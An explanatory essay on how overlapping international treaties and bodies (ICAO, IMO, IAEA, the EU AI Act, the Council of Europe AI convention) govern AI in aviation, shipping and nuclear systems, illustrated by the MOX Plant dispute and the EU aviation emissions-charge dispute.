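# AI in aviation, shipping and nuclear systems: overlapping international rules, which ones prevail, and where the gaps are

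## Treaty conflict, regime complexes and the bodies involved

Artificial intelligence in aircraft, ships and nuclear installations falls under several sets of international rules at once. Each industry has its own treaties and its own body: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments have since added general AI laws that cover every industry, the best known being the European Union's AI Act. The law of the sea, trade agreements and security agreements also apply to some of the same machines. Lawyers call the treaties, rules and bodies through which states govern one subject a regime, and nobody has ranked these regimes. Their rules may conflict, duplicate each other, divide the work sensibly, or leave some uses of AI uncovered. Such gaps matter most where the risk is catastrophic,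 meaning harm on the scale of mass deaths or the loss of systems on which whole societies depend.

Suppose a cargo ship steered by software is registered in state C. Its operator supervises it from a control room in state A, and it is sailing to a port in A along the coast of state B. As the flag State, the state where the ship is registered, C must control the ship and has issued its safety certificates under IMO conventions. A has authority over the people in the control room, and its inspectors can board the ship in port. B has certain powers over ships in its coastal waters under the law of the sea. Suppose also that A and B, but not C, have joined a new treaty that bars ships from steering by AI until an independent auditor has examined the software. The ship's certificates are in order, but nobody has audited its software. Whether A may turn the ship away, must do so, or must let it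 dock depends on how binding each of these rules is and on which treaties the three states share.

### What ICAO, IMO and IAEA can impose

ICAO has broad power to write rules, but its member states can easily opt out of them. Article 37 of the Chicago Convention of 1944 (United Nations, 1948), which created ICAO, commits states to seek "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their aviation rules. It also instructs ICAO to adopt international standards on subjects including airworthiness, air traffic control and personnel licensing, and on any other matter that bears on the safety, regularity and efficiency of air navigation. This last category leaves room for a standard on machine learning. Under Article 38, however, a state that finds a standard impracticable, or thinks a different rule necessary, need only notify ICAO of the difference. After an amendment, it has sixty days to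 do so. The ICAO Council then informs every other state.

Most of the pressure to conform comes from other states. If an aircraft fell short of an international airworthiness standard when its home authority certified it, Article 39 requires its certificate to list every shortcoming, and Article 40 bars it from international flights unless the states it enters give permission. The ICAO Council can also report a breach to the member states and, if nothing changes, to the Assembly. Two limits matter for AI. Under Article 41, a new airworthiness standard does not apply to aircraft types whose makers submit a prototype for certification within three years of its adoption, so a standard on AI in the cockpit would not cover a generation of designs already in preparation. Article 3 limits the convention to civil aircraft (ICAO, 1944), which excludes military, customs and police aircraft, although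 states promise to have due regard for the safety of civil aviation when they write rules for those fleets.

IMO works mainly through treaties. According to *Conventions*, its guide to them, it is responsible for more than fifty, and each binds only the governments that have formally accepted it. Governments amended the 1960 version of SOLAS, the convention on the safety of life at sea, six times between 1966 and 1973, but none of those amendments gathered enough acceptances to take effect. Under the 1974 version, a technical amendment instead counts as accepted after two years, which IMO's Maritime Safety Committee can shorten to one, unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. IMO calls this tacit acceptance, and amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. Because of the tonnage test, a handful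 of very large ship registries could together block a rule on navigation software that nearly every other government wanted.

IMO has no power to enforce its conventions. The flag state inspects its own ships and sets the penalties. A port state can hold a foreign ship if there are clear grounds to believe that the ship's condition does not match its certificate. This gives state A some power over the vessel in the example, but only while it is in port. IMO also adopts codes and guidelines, which states may follow or ignore until a convention makes them compulsory, as SOLAS did with the code on carrying dangerous goods. IMO planned for its code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code, to be voluntary at first.

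The IAEA's safety standards bind the fewest states. Article III.A.6 of the IAEA's statute allows the agency to set standards that protect health and reduce danger to life and property, and to apply them to its own operations and to operations that use materials, equipment, services or information from the agency. The article does not require a state that builds and runs a reactor without such help to follow the standards, though the state can write them into its own law, and other treaties may commit it to more. An older IAEA overview describes the resulting law as a mix of legally binding rules and advisory standards. The agency's inspections belong to a separate function, safeguards, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to military use, and they are not meant to assess a plant's control software.

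### Strict and loose conflict

Lawyers disagree about when two treaties conflict, and their choice of definition determines how often the rules of the three sector bodies can be said to conflict with a general AI treaty. Martti Koskenniemi led a study of the problem from 2002 to 2006 for the International Law Commission, the United Nations' expert body for developing international law. Koskenniemi (2006), in *Fragmentation of International Law*, described a strict definition, under which two treaties conflict when a state can comply with one only by breaching the other. Wilfred Jenks had drawn a similar line in 1953 between true conflicts and mere "divergences". Under looser definitions, two treaties also conflict when one frustrates the goals of the other, as a trade treaty may frustrate an environmental one even though no state has to breach either. Koskenniemi adopted a wide definition,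 under which two rules conflict when they suggest different ways of dealing with a problem.

One treaty may give a state a right that another forbids it to exercise. The state can obey both by not exercising the right, so on the strict definition the treaties do not conflict. In a 2003 book on conflicts between norms, Joost Pauwelyn counted this as a conflict, because otherwise the prohibition would win every time without anyone having argued that it should. This matters at sea, where much of the law consists of rights to navigate.

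Under the strict definition, an AI treaty would rarely conflict with ICAO standards. If the treaty obliged a state to require something that an ICAO standard ruled out, the state could notify a difference under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention and keep both commitments. This would reduce the uniformity that states gave ICAO its standard-setting power to achieve, so the rules would conflict only in the loose sense. States have no such general right to depart from the articles of the Convention itself. Most states can also depart from an IAEA safety standard without breaking the agency's statute. Under SOLAS, however, a government that did not object to an amendment in time must follow it once it takes effect, so a contrary duty under an AI treaty would put that government in a strict conflict. Software rules are therefore more likely to produce a strict conflict in shipping than in aviation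 or nuclear systems.

The main treaty rule on conflicts between successive treaties covers those on "the same subject matter", and some writers have concluded that it cannot apply between, for example, a trade treaty and an environmental treaty. An airline's lawyers could likewise argue that it does not apply between the Chicago Convention and a new AI treaty, because one is about aviation and the other about AI. Koskenniemi rejected this reasoning, pointing out that a treaty on carrying chemicals by sea relates at least to the law of the sea, environmental law, trade law and maritime transport. Following the Dutch lawyer E. W. Vierdag, Koskenniemi proposed that two treaties share a subject matter if applying their rules to the same facts gives incompatible results. By that test, an AI treaty and a shipping convention would share a subject matter if they set incompatible requirements for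 a ship steered by software.

### The rules for ranking treaties

Most of the rules come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs how states make, interpret and end treaties. The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006) arranged these rules, and some that the convention leaves out, into 42 conclusions. The conclusions have only persuasive force. The UN General Assembly took note of them in December 2006, according to the Commission's guide to the topic, but did nothing to make them binding.

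When several rules bear on the same issue, lawyers should first interpret them, as far as possible, as a single set of compatible obligations. The rules for deciding which obligation prevails apply only to conflicts that remain.

**Conflict clauses.** The simplest solution is for drafters to include a conflict clause, which states how the treaty relates to other treaties. Under Article 30(2) of the Vienna Convention, if a treaty specifies that it is subject to another treaty, or compatible with it, the other treaty prevails. The Commission advised drafters to make such clauses specific and to link them to a means of settling disputes. It added that a clause cannot take away the rights of states outside the treaty.

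The Council of Europe's convention on AI, for example, contains what lawyers call a disconnection clause. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The convention is the first binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 27, parties that belong to the EU apply EU rules among themselves and the full convention towards everyone else, provided that they respect its object and purpose. EU law, chiefly the AI Act, would therefore govern a dispute between France and Germany about an AI system in a port, while the convention would govern one between France and Japan. Article 27 also covers other parties to the extent that EU rules bind them, which could matter for Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, all signatories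 with close legal ties to the EU. The clause avoids the problem the Commission warned about because parties outside the EU rules, such as Japan, lose nothing by it.

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, but the EU is not a member of the Council. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still listed 21 signatories and only that ratification. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, signature alone only requires a state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join.

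The convention's reach over private companies, which run most ships and airliners, also varies by party. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to private actors through the AI Act. Norway has promised to apply them directly, and Ukraine to take "other appropriate measures". Control rooms in Norway and Ukraine could therefore have rather different duties even after both states ratify.

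**Article 30 and the later treaty.** When a treaty contains no conflict clause, Article 30 falls back on *lex posterior*, the maxim that a later rule prevails over an earlier one. If every party to the older treaty has also joined the newer one, the older treaty continues to apply only so far as it is compatible with the newer. *Successive Treaties*, a textbook chapter by a former legal counsellor at the British foreign ministry, reads Article 30 together with Article 59, under which a later treaty may end or suspend the earlier one altogether. It also notes that careful interpretation can often remove the inconsistency first.

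The harder case, which is also the usual one for AI, is when only some states join the new treaty. In a simplified version of the ship example, A, B and C all belong to an older shipping treaty that requires each of them to open its ports to any ship with a valid certificate from its flag State. (Real conventions give port inspectors more discretion.) The newer AI treaty binds only A and B, and requires them to refuse any ship whose steering software no auditor has examined.

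Under Article 30(4)(a), the newer treaty governs between A and B. An unaudited ship under B's flag has no right to dock in A, and B cannot complain because it agreed to the change. Under Article 30(4)(b), the older treaty governs between A and C because it is the only one both have joined. C never accepted the audits, so A must let C's unaudited ship dock. But A has also promised B to refuse every unaudited ship. A cannot keep both promises, so this is a treaty conflict even in Jenks's strict sense.

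If state A has made incompatible treaty commitments to states B and C, Article 30 determines what A owes to each and, in paragraph 5, leaves open A's responsibility for making them. The International Law Commission concluded that A remains bound to B and C separately and risks responsibility for breaching one of the treaties, unless the states concerned agree otherwise. No general rule settles which treaty A should breach. In practice A will choose according to which state it would be worse to offend, so if C runs one of the world's largest ship registries, A may well breach its treaty with B.

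A and B could have avoided the conflict by promising in their treaty to audit only ships under their own flags. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention allows some parties to a multilateral treaty to modify it among themselves, provided they leave the other parties' rights intact and do not defeat the treaty's purpose. Under that narrower promise, C would have had no grievance, but its unaudited ship would still sail past B and dock in A, so A and B would lose the protection they wanted from their treaty.

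The Commission considered the later-treaty rule strongest between treaties of the same regime, such as one shipping convention and its successor. Between treaties of different regimes, the later one is not presumed to prevail, and states should try to accommodate both. So a general AI treaty would not override SOLAS merely by being newer. It is also unclear which date counts for SOLAS. The convention dates from 1974, but states have amended it many times, and a lawyer could argue for the date of the convention or of the particular amendment.

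**The more specific rule.** Under the maxim *lex specialis*, the more specific rule prevails over the more general one. The maxim is not in the Vienna Convention, but the Commission treated it as a generally accepted technique because a specific rule usually takes better account of the circumstances and of what the states intended. The general rule still guides interpretation and applies wherever the specific rule is silent. It may also prevail if the specific rule would frustrate the general rule's purpose, harm third parties who benefit from the general rule, or upset the balance of rights that the general rule established.

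Sector bodies have the most to gain from *lex specialis*, the maxim that a more specific rule prevails over a general one, because each can present its own rules as the specific ones. But SOLAS is specific to ships and covers technology in general, while an AI treaty is specific to AI and covers its uses in general. A shipping lawyer and an AI regulator can therefore each invoke the maxim in good faith against the other. The International Law Commission advises deciding in context whether specificity or date should count for more, which does not settle the disagreement.

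Two of the Commission's other conclusions help more. General law fills the gap where a special regime has no rule on a matter, so a sector treaty that contains nothing on machine learning does not exclude other law. General law also applies again if a special regime fails, meaning that its rules have no reasonable prospect of achieving their aims or its institutions do not do the job for which states created them. The Commission set no deadline for failure and tied the judgement to the regime's founding documents, so a few slow years at IMO or ICAO would hardly qualify. A sector body that went decades without any rule on AI would have a weaker claim to priority.

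Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention requires anyone interpreting a treaty to consider other "relevant rules of international law" that apply between its parties, an aim the International Law Commission called systemic integration. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice refused to read a 1955 treaty between Iran and the United States as operating wholly independently of the rest of international law. A treaty can also be read to cover later technology. In 2005 an arbitral tribunal held that an 1839 treaty giving Belgium a right of transit through the Netherlands covered the modernisation of the railway on that route, because the states had meant the right to last and to serve commerce.

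This is probably the most useful of the rules for AI, since it doesn't require one treaty to override another. "Airworthiness" in the Chicago Convention is broad enough to cover the reliability of a learned control system, and a tribunal could look to newer law on AI when deciding what the word now requires. The weight of that law would depend on who has accepted it. The Commission thought other treaties especially relevant when the parties to the treaty being interpreted have also joined them. A convention with 21 signatories and one ratification is therefore weak evidence of how the nearly two hundred parties to the Chicago Convention understand the term.

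**The UN Charter.** Article 103 gives UN members' Charter obligations priority over their obligations under any other agreement, and the Commission read this to include binding Security Council decisions. The leading case concerns aviation. After the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988, Libya relied on the 1971 Montreal Convention on crimes against aircraft to resist handing over two suspects. The Security Council ordered it to cooperate, and in 1992 the International Court of Justice held, at a preliminary stage, that the order prevailed over the convention. The Council could in principle override ICAO, IMO and IAEA rules on AI in the same way. Any of its five permanent members can veto such a decision, including the United States and China, where most leading AI developers are based.

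The few norms from which states may never depart, such as the bans on genocide and slavery, rank above even Charter obligations. They make a conflicting rule void, whereas Article 103 only sets it aside to the extent of the conflict. Disputes over software audits will rarely involve these norms.

### Codes, private standards and national law

All these techniques apply only to rules that bind states under international law, and much of what governs AI in practice is not binding in this way. The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states "governed by international law". A voluntary IMO code does not meet the definition, because the states that adopted it did not undertake to follow it. If the code recommends one thing and an AI treaty requires another, Article 30 does not apply, and the state can follow the treaty without breaching any obligation. The code may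 still help in interpreting a treaty. If every party to SOLAS endorsed a code as the correct reading of a SOLAS rule, a lawyer could present it as a "subsequent agreement" on the rule's meaning under Article 31(3)(a).

Private standards are further removed from the rules on treaty conflict. Engineering bodies write them, manufacturers and insurers rely on them, and states are not parties to them. No rule of international law ranks two such standards that contradict each other, or one that contradicts a treaty, even though a private software standard may affect an aircraft maker more than anything in the Chicago Convention.

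Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from invoking its own law to justify breaking a treaty. If state A has promised state C an open port, A cannot justify turning away C's ships by citing its own statute banning unaudited ships, however sensible the statute's purpose. The EU's AI Act complicates this a little, because the EU makes its laws under its own treaties, and those laws bind 27 states. The result is much the same for a country outside the EU. Whether the Act counts as internal law or as the product of a treaty among Europeans, that country has not agreed to it, and what EU members owe it depends on the treaties they share with it.

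Article 4 also limits the Vienna Convention to treaties that states concluded after it entered into force for them, which was 1980 at the earliest. The Chicago Convention, the IAEA Statute and the 1974 SOLAS convention are all older. Lawyers therefore apply the Vienna Convention's rules to them as customary law, which binds states independently of the Convention. IMO's guide refers readers to Article 30 for overlapping treaties without mentioning the time limit.

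### Regime complexes

The Commission examined how rules relate to each other but deliberately did not consider which institution has authority over a case, a question it thought best left to the institutions themselves. Political scientists have written more about this. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term regime complex in 2004 for a set of regimes that cover the same subject with no agreed ranking among them. They were studying the rules on plant genetic resources, where agreements on agriculture, biodiversity and intellectual property all covered the same seeds. They found that existing rules elsewhere always shape what negotiators in such a setting can propose. Inconsistencies concentrate at the boundaries between agreements, and states often resolve them, if at all, while carrying out the rules.

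Robert Keohane and Victor applied the idea to climate change in 2011. They placed regime complexes in the middle of a range that runs from a single, comprehensive regime with a clear hierarchy to a set of bodies with hardly any links between them. They argue that complexes arise because governments' interests differ and the issue combines many problems, so no single agreement suits enough governments. AI in transport and energy fits that description well, since a state with a large merchant fleet and no reactors has little reason to want the same institution as a state with many reactors and little shipping.

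In 2009, Karen Alter and Sophie Meunier focused on what governments do with the overlap. The best-known tactic is forum shopping, in which a party chooses the body most likely to give the result it wants from among several with a claim to the matter. A government may also move a whole subject to a more favourable body, or deliberately create a rule in one body that contradicts a rule it dislikes in another, to try to loosen the disliked rule. In the example of the ship, state C would want IMO to handle AI steering, since fleet size counts there and C's certificates carry weight. B would prefer the AI treaty, whose members have already accepted audits. Each could defend its choice with a respectable legal argument, *lex specialis* for C and the rule that the later treaty prevails for B.

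The choice of forum also affects how the law is interpreted. Koskenniemi's example was the British nuclear plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, whose possible environmental effects came before three procedures under three sets of treaties. The tribunal under the law of the sea convention reasoned that even identical rights exist separately in each treaty, and that judges applying the same words in different treaties may properly reach different results.

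## The MOX Plant dispute over nuclear discharges at sea

Ireland's dispute with Britain over Sellafield went before four tribunals and fell under nuclear, maritime and European law. British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), a state-owned company, had built a plant there to make mixed oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides for reactors. Most of the plant's raw material came from THORP, a neighbouring plant that reprocessed spent fuel. Ireland objected to the radioactive waste the MOX plant would discharge into the Irish Sea, the extra work it would bring to THORP, and the shipping of nuclear material to and from the site. It also feared an accident or a terrorist attack.

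The European Commission had already examined the plant's waste under Euratom, the 1957 treaty through which European states regulate civil nuclear energy. Article 37 requires a government to send the Commission data on any plan to dispose of radioactive waste. In February 1997 the Commission concluded that normal discharges would expose people in other member states to a negligible dose, and that an accident on the scale considered in Britain's data would not significantly affect their health. The nearest point in Ireland was 184 kilometres away. These details come from the award in a later arbitration, which the United Nations published as *Proceedings pursuant to the OSPAR Convention* (2003). Euratom law also required Britain to show that the plant's benefits outweighed its harm to health. After five public consultations, British ministers approved the plant on 3 October 2001.

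### Articles 281 and 282

Ireland and Britain had both joined the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), which lets one party start a binding procedure against another over the convention's meaning or application. If two states have not accepted the same court, as Ireland and Britain had not, the case goes to arbitrators under the convention's Annex VII. The drafters expected states to have other agreements on settling the same disputes, and wrote two clauses to deal with those agreements.

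Under Article 281, if the parties have agreed to settle a dispute by some other peaceful means, such as negotiation, the convention's procedures apply only if those means fail and the agreement does not exclude further procedures. Under Article 282, if the parties have agreed that either of them may send "such dispute" to a procedure that leads to a binding decision, that procedure replaces the convention's unless they decide otherwise. Both are conflict clauses, but they determine which tribunal hears a case, not which duty prevails.

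"Such dispute" means a dispute about the law of the sea convention. Sellafield also fell under the Euratom treaty, the European Community treaty (the Community was the main predecessor of today's EU) and the 1992 OSPAR Convention on pollution in the north-east Atlantic. Each of these three had its own binding procedure for disputes about its terms. Britain argued that these procedures displaced arbitration under the law of the sea convention. Ireland replied that its rights under the four treaties were cumulative and that it could choose which to rely on.

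### The Law of the Sea Tribunal

An Annex VII tribunal takes months to form. In the meantime, a state can ask the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a standing court in Hamburg, for binding interim orders called provisional measures. In November 2001 Ireland asked ITLOS to suspend the plant's authorisation and stop the related shipments. Britain planned to start commissioning the plant around 20 December.

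In *The MOX Plant Case (Ireland v. United Kingdom)* (2001), ITLOS rejected Britain's argument from Article 282. It reasoned that the other three procedures dealt with disputes about the other three treaties, while Ireland was suing only under the law of the sea convention. Koskenniemi cited its reasoning that identical duties in different treaties have "a separate existence", and that judges may read them differently because the treaties differ in context, purpose, drafting history and how their parties have since applied them. ITLOS only had to find that the arbitrators would have jurisdiction on a first look, so its ruling did not bind them on the point.

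Ireland still did not get an order stopping the plant. The judges considered only the short period before the arbitrators took over, and found no urgency that justified such an order. Britain had assured them that commissioning the plant would bring no additional sea transports of radioactive material, and that no MOX fuel would leave the plant before October 2002. Ireland had also argued that the precautionary principle put the burden on Britain to show that the plant would do no harm. The judges did not adopt this argument, but held that "prudence and caution" required the two states to cooperate. They unanimously ordered both to exchange information, monitor the risks to the Irish Sea and devise measures against pollution where appropriate.

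### The OSPAR arbitration

Ireland had begun a separate arbitration under the OSPAR Convention in June 2001, before ministers approved the plant. British authorities had commissioned two reports from consultants on the plant's economic case and published them with passages removed to protect BNFL's commercial interests. Ireland wanted the full texts. Article 9 of the convention requires governments to ensure that their authorities make available information on the state of the sea and on activities that adversely affect it or are likely to.

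The drafters had modelled Article 9 on a European directive of 1990, and Britain argued that, like the directive, it required only a domestic system for handling requests. The arbitrators held, by two to one, that Britain also had to release whatever information the article covered. The directive sent people whose requests had failed to national courts, whereas OSPAR gave states an arbitration procedure. The majority quoted the ITLOS reasoning that rights under different treaties exist separately, and concluded that Ireland could choose between the European Court of Justice and an OSPAR tribunal. In their view, the similar wording was meant to create uniform standards, not to rank one set of remedies above another.

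Ireland lost on the next point, also by two to one. It had listed 14 categories of missing information, including sales volumes, the price of the fuel, the number of employees and the likely number of plutonium shipments. A different pair of arbitrators found that none of this was information on the state of the sea, and that Ireland had not shown that it concerned activities likely to harm the sea. Ireland had argued that without the economic reports there would have been no plant and so no discharges. The pair answered that the convention's drafters had not meant to cover everything that contributed, however remotely, to an activity.

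Ireland also relied on the Aarhus Convention of 1998, which expressly covers economic analyses used in environmental decisions. Neither state had ratified it, and the arbitrators said they could not apply "legally unperfected instruments".

### The Annex VII arbitration

Five arbitrators opened hearings on Ireland's main claim in The Hague on 10 June 2003. Ireland alleged that Britain had broken the law of the sea convention's rules on pollution prevention, cooperation and environmental assessment. Five days before the hearings, the arbitrators had learned that the European Commission was considering legal action over the case. They responded in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The MOX Plant Case, Ireland v. United Kingdom, Order N° 3* (2003).

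The arbitrators agreed with ITLOS that they had prima facie jurisdiction, and they did not think the OSPAR Convention covered enough of the dispute to trigger Article 281 or 282. European law was a more serious obstacle. The European Community had joined the law of the sea convention alongside its member states, and it was unclear which of the convention's subjects the members had handed over to it. Both governments accepted that Article 282 would end the arbitration if the European Court of Justice had exclusive jurisdiction over the whole convention between member states. Neither argued that it did, but the arbitrators could not be sure the court would not find otherwise, and noted that the two governments could not settle the question themselves. They suspended the case, citing "mutual respect and comity" between courts and the risk of two conflicting decisions.

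The arbitrators refused Ireland's request for interim protection, which included a ban on liquid waste discharges from the MOX plant. They could order measures to protect the sea only against "serious" harm, and Ireland's own Attorney General had accepted that the plant's discharges were not of significant magnitude. They also saw no urgent risk of irreparable harm to Ireland's rights. They kept the ITLOS cooperation order in force, observed that cooperation may not always have been timely or effective, and recommended that the two governments review how their agencies shared information.

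The Commission sued Ireland on 30 October 2003. Two weeks later, the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The MOX Plant Case, Ireland v. United Kingdom, Order N° 4* (2003) extended the suspension until the European judgment, as Ireland had asked.

### The European Court of Justice

The Commission relied mainly on Article 292 of the Community's treaty, in which member states promised to settle disputes about the treaty only by the methods it provided. Article 193 of the Euratom treaty contained a matching promise. According to *MOX Plant Dispute* (2006), a case note from Cambridge University Press, scholars and judges had paid almost no attention to Article 292 in fifty years. Britain intervened on the Commission's side and Sweden on Ireland's.

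Ireland maintained that no part of its dispute with Britain fell within the jurisdiction of the European Court of Justice. The Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, thought the European Commission need only show that European law governed some part of the dispute. As quoted by Ecolex, an environmental law database, the same opinion said member states may not go outside the European system because another course seems "more appropriate", which amounts to a ban on forum shopping.

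The European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland on 30 May 2006. According to the official summary of *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2006), the Community belonged to the law of the sea convention, and its own rules already covered most of the matters in the pollution articles that Ireland had invoked. By joining the convention, the Community had therefore taken on those articles as its own commitments, which made them part of European law. Article 292 reserved disputes between members about European law for the court, so the dispute belonged there. Ireland had committed a further breach by putting European directives before the arbitrators, and another by suing without first informing and consulting the Community's institutions.

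The judges added that no international agreement could alter the division of powers in the European treaties. But they did not need to set aside the law of the sea convention, because they read its Article 282 as giving precedence to the European system. ITLOS had read the article the other way because it considered that the European court dealt only with disputes about the European treaties. That reasoning fails if the convention has become part of European law. The argument that identical duties have a "separate existence" therefore holds only where no legal order has absorbed one treaty into another, so it is much stronger between Japan and Canada, for example, than between two EU members.

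Ireland could still seek a ruling on the plant from the European court, where one member state can sue another. The Irish minister Dick Roche said so after the judgment, according to *Ireland acted 'illegally' by bringing Sellafield case to UN* in The Irish Times, but Ireland never brought such a case. In February 2007 it withdrew its claim from arbitration. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The MOX Plant Case, Ireland v. United Kingdom, Order N° 6* (2008) closed the proceedings in June 2008 and divided the tribunal's expenses equally between the two governments.

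### Jurisdiction and safety

The law of the sea convention gave Ireland a right to arbitration, but the European treaties forbade it to use that right against another member. Ireland could have complied with every treaty by not suing, so this was a treaty conflict only in Pauwelyn's wider sense, which includes cases where one treaty forbids what another permits. The prohibition prevailed, but the judges first explained why the convention itself allowed for it.

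The European court prevailed largely because both states had permanently accepted its jurisdiction, and because the Commission could sue either state on its own initiative and later ask for fines if that state ignored a judgment. The arbitrators had neither advantage, and they stopped work almost three years before the European court ruled, mainly out of caution. ICAO, IMO and the IAEA have no equivalent of the Commission.

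The treaties' substantive rules mostly overlapped, with several requiring Britain to limit or assess the same pollution, but they did not produce a thorough review of the plant's safety. The Commission's 1997 opinion came closest, but it covered only waste and relied on data Britain had supplied. Ireland had also complained that Britain had not assessed the risk of a terrorist attack on the plant or its shipments and had no adequate plan for responding to one. In 2003 Ireland asked to see any reappraisal of that threat since September 2001, including the threat to Sellafield's tanks of radioactive waste. No tribunal ruled on these claims, which came closer than Ireland's others to addressing catastrophic risk.

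The case offers little guidance on disputes between states that do not share a court, because the European judgment depended on both governments belonging to the Community and Euratom. Britain left both the EU and Euratom in 2020, so Ireland's promise to keep disputes with fellow members inside the European system would no longer cover a claim against Britain. Ireland would probably still have to consult EU institutions before suing, because the EU remains a party to the law of the sea convention.

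Outside the EU, more will depend on the wording of each new treaty. If a treaty on AI-steered ships sent disputes only to negotiation, Article 281 would apply, and a state could still go to arbitration under the law of the sea convention once talks had failed, unless the AI treaty ruled out arbitration. Under Article 282, a binding tribunal for the AI treaty could displace that arbitration. But on the ITLOS reading, it would do so only if the treaty also gave it power to decide disputes about the law of the sea convention, so drafters who want a single tribunal for such ships would need to include that power.

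## The dispute over EU carbon charges on foreign airlines

In 2012 the EU began charging airlines from the United States, China and India for their carbon emissions. Unlike Ireland and Britain in their dispute over Sellafield, the EU and these countries shared no court that could end the dispute that followed, and it was still going on in December 2026.

The charge comes from the EU's emissions trading system, which started in 2005 with power plants and factories. The EU caps total emissions and issues a matching number of allowances, which companies can buy and sell. Companies must hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Directive 2008/101 added aviation from January 2012. It applied to airlines of any nationality and covered every flight that took off from or landed at an airport in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein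 and Norway. An airline that handed over too few allowances had to pay €100 for each missing tonne and still supply the missing allowances.

ICAO had no comparable measure. Its environment committee had concluded in 2004 that a global trading scheme under a new ICAO treaty was too unattractive to pursue.

### A flight from San Francisco to London

The airlines' favourite example was a flight from San Francisco to London, which was then in the EU. By their figures, 29% of its emissions occurred over the United States, 37% over Canada, 25% over the high seas and only 9% in EU airspace. If the aircraft burned 60 tonnes of kerosene, at about 3.15 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of fuel, it would emit 189 tonnes. The airline would owe allowances for all 189 tonnes, although only about 17 were emitted in EU airspace.

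The cost to airlines was small at first because the EU gave them 85% of the aviation allowances for free in 2012. The directive also let the EU exempt flights arriving from any country that adopted its own measures against aviation emissions. The main objection was to the principle of Europe regulating what an American aircraft did over Canada.

### The airlines' arguments and the court's answers

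The Air Transport Association of America, a trade body, and several of its member airlines challenged the British rules that implemented the directive. The High Court in London referred the case to the European Court of Justice, which upheld the directive on 21 December 2011 in Case C-366/10.

The airlines relied first on the Chicago Convention, which gives each state complete sovereignty over its own airspace. The convention also bars charges levied solely for the right to enter or leave a country, and exempts fuel already on board an arriving aircraft from customs duties. The court declined to test the directive against the convention because the EU itself had not joined it, although all the member states had. Such a treaty binds the EU only if the EU has taken over all its members' powers in the field, and in aviation it had taken over many but not all. In the MOX case, by contrast, the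 Community had joined the law of the sea convention, which made that convention part of European law.

Each member state still owed its Chicago Convention duties to countries outside the EU, and another government could bring a complaint against it before the ICAO Council under Article 84. The United States had brought such a complaint in 2000 over a European rule restricting older aircraft fitted with noise-reducing kits. It named the 15 member states because it could not name the EU. The EU repealed the rule in 2002, after ICAO had agreed on a common approach to aircraft noise.

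The airlines also relied on the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which the EU had joined. They argued that Article 2(2), which commits industrialised countries to limit aviation emissions "working through" ICAO, barred the EU from acting alone. The court held that the protocol let the parties decide how and how fast to meet their commitments, so the article was not precise and unconditional enough for an airline to invoke. The court did not decide whether the EU had breached the article.

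The airlines did better with the 2007 air transport agreement between the United States and the EU, because the court accepted that they could rely on several of its articles. One exempted fuel from taxes and charges, but the court held that the scheme was not a charge on fuel, because what an airline paid also depended on its free allowances and the market price, and an airline with spare allowances could make a profit. This is the least convincing part of the judgment, because the number of allowances an airline owes is its fuel consumption multiplied by a constant. The court also found that the agreement allowed a trading scheme that applied equally to all airlines on the routes it covered.

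The last argument relied on customary law. The court accepted that states are sovereign over their own airspace, that no state may claim the high seas and that aircraft may fly over them freely. It found too little evidence of a rule that only the state of registration may regulate an aircraft over the high seas. Because the principles it accepted are broad, it checked only for manifest errors by the EU's lawmakers, and found none. The directive applied to airlines that chose to use a European airport, where the member state had full jurisdiction over their aircraft, and not to aircraft that merely crossed European airspace. The EU could set conditions for using its airports, and could count emissions released elsewhere because they contributed to pollution in Europe.

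The judgment settled the matter inside the EU. Governments elsewhere had no obligation to accept it.

### Retaliation and "stop the clock"

Opposing governments had begun organising before the court ruled. In November 2011, 26 of the 36 members of the ICAO Council backed a declaration urging the EU to leave foreign airlines out of its carbon charging scheme. In February 2012, 23 countries, among them the United States, China, India and Russia, met in Moscow and listed possible countermeasures, including Article 84 proceedings, a review of air services agreements and extra charges on European airlines. China barred its airlines from joining the scheme without government approval.

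The United States responded with the European Union Emissions Trading Scheme Prohibition Act, which President Obama signed in November 2012. It told the Secretary of Transportation to bar US airlines from complying with the EU scheme if the Secretary judged a ban to be in the public interest. The Secretary never issued one. A ban would have forced an American airline flying to Paris to break either US or EU law, or stop flying there. The treaties created no such direct conflict, because no state had promised both to charge foreign airlines for emissions and not to charge them. Koskenniemi's wide definition of conflict therefore fits the treaty dispute better than Jenks's strict one.

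The EU had already given way on 12 November 2012, when the European Commission proposed to "stop the clock" on carbon charges for flights to and from the rest of the world, days after the ICAO Council set up a high-level group on emissions. The EU enacted the exemption in April 2013 and has renewed it ever since. Brazzola (2026), in *EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy*, attributed the retreat mainly to pressure from China and the United States, and noted that the EU made it conditional on ICAO finding a global solution.

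### CORSIA

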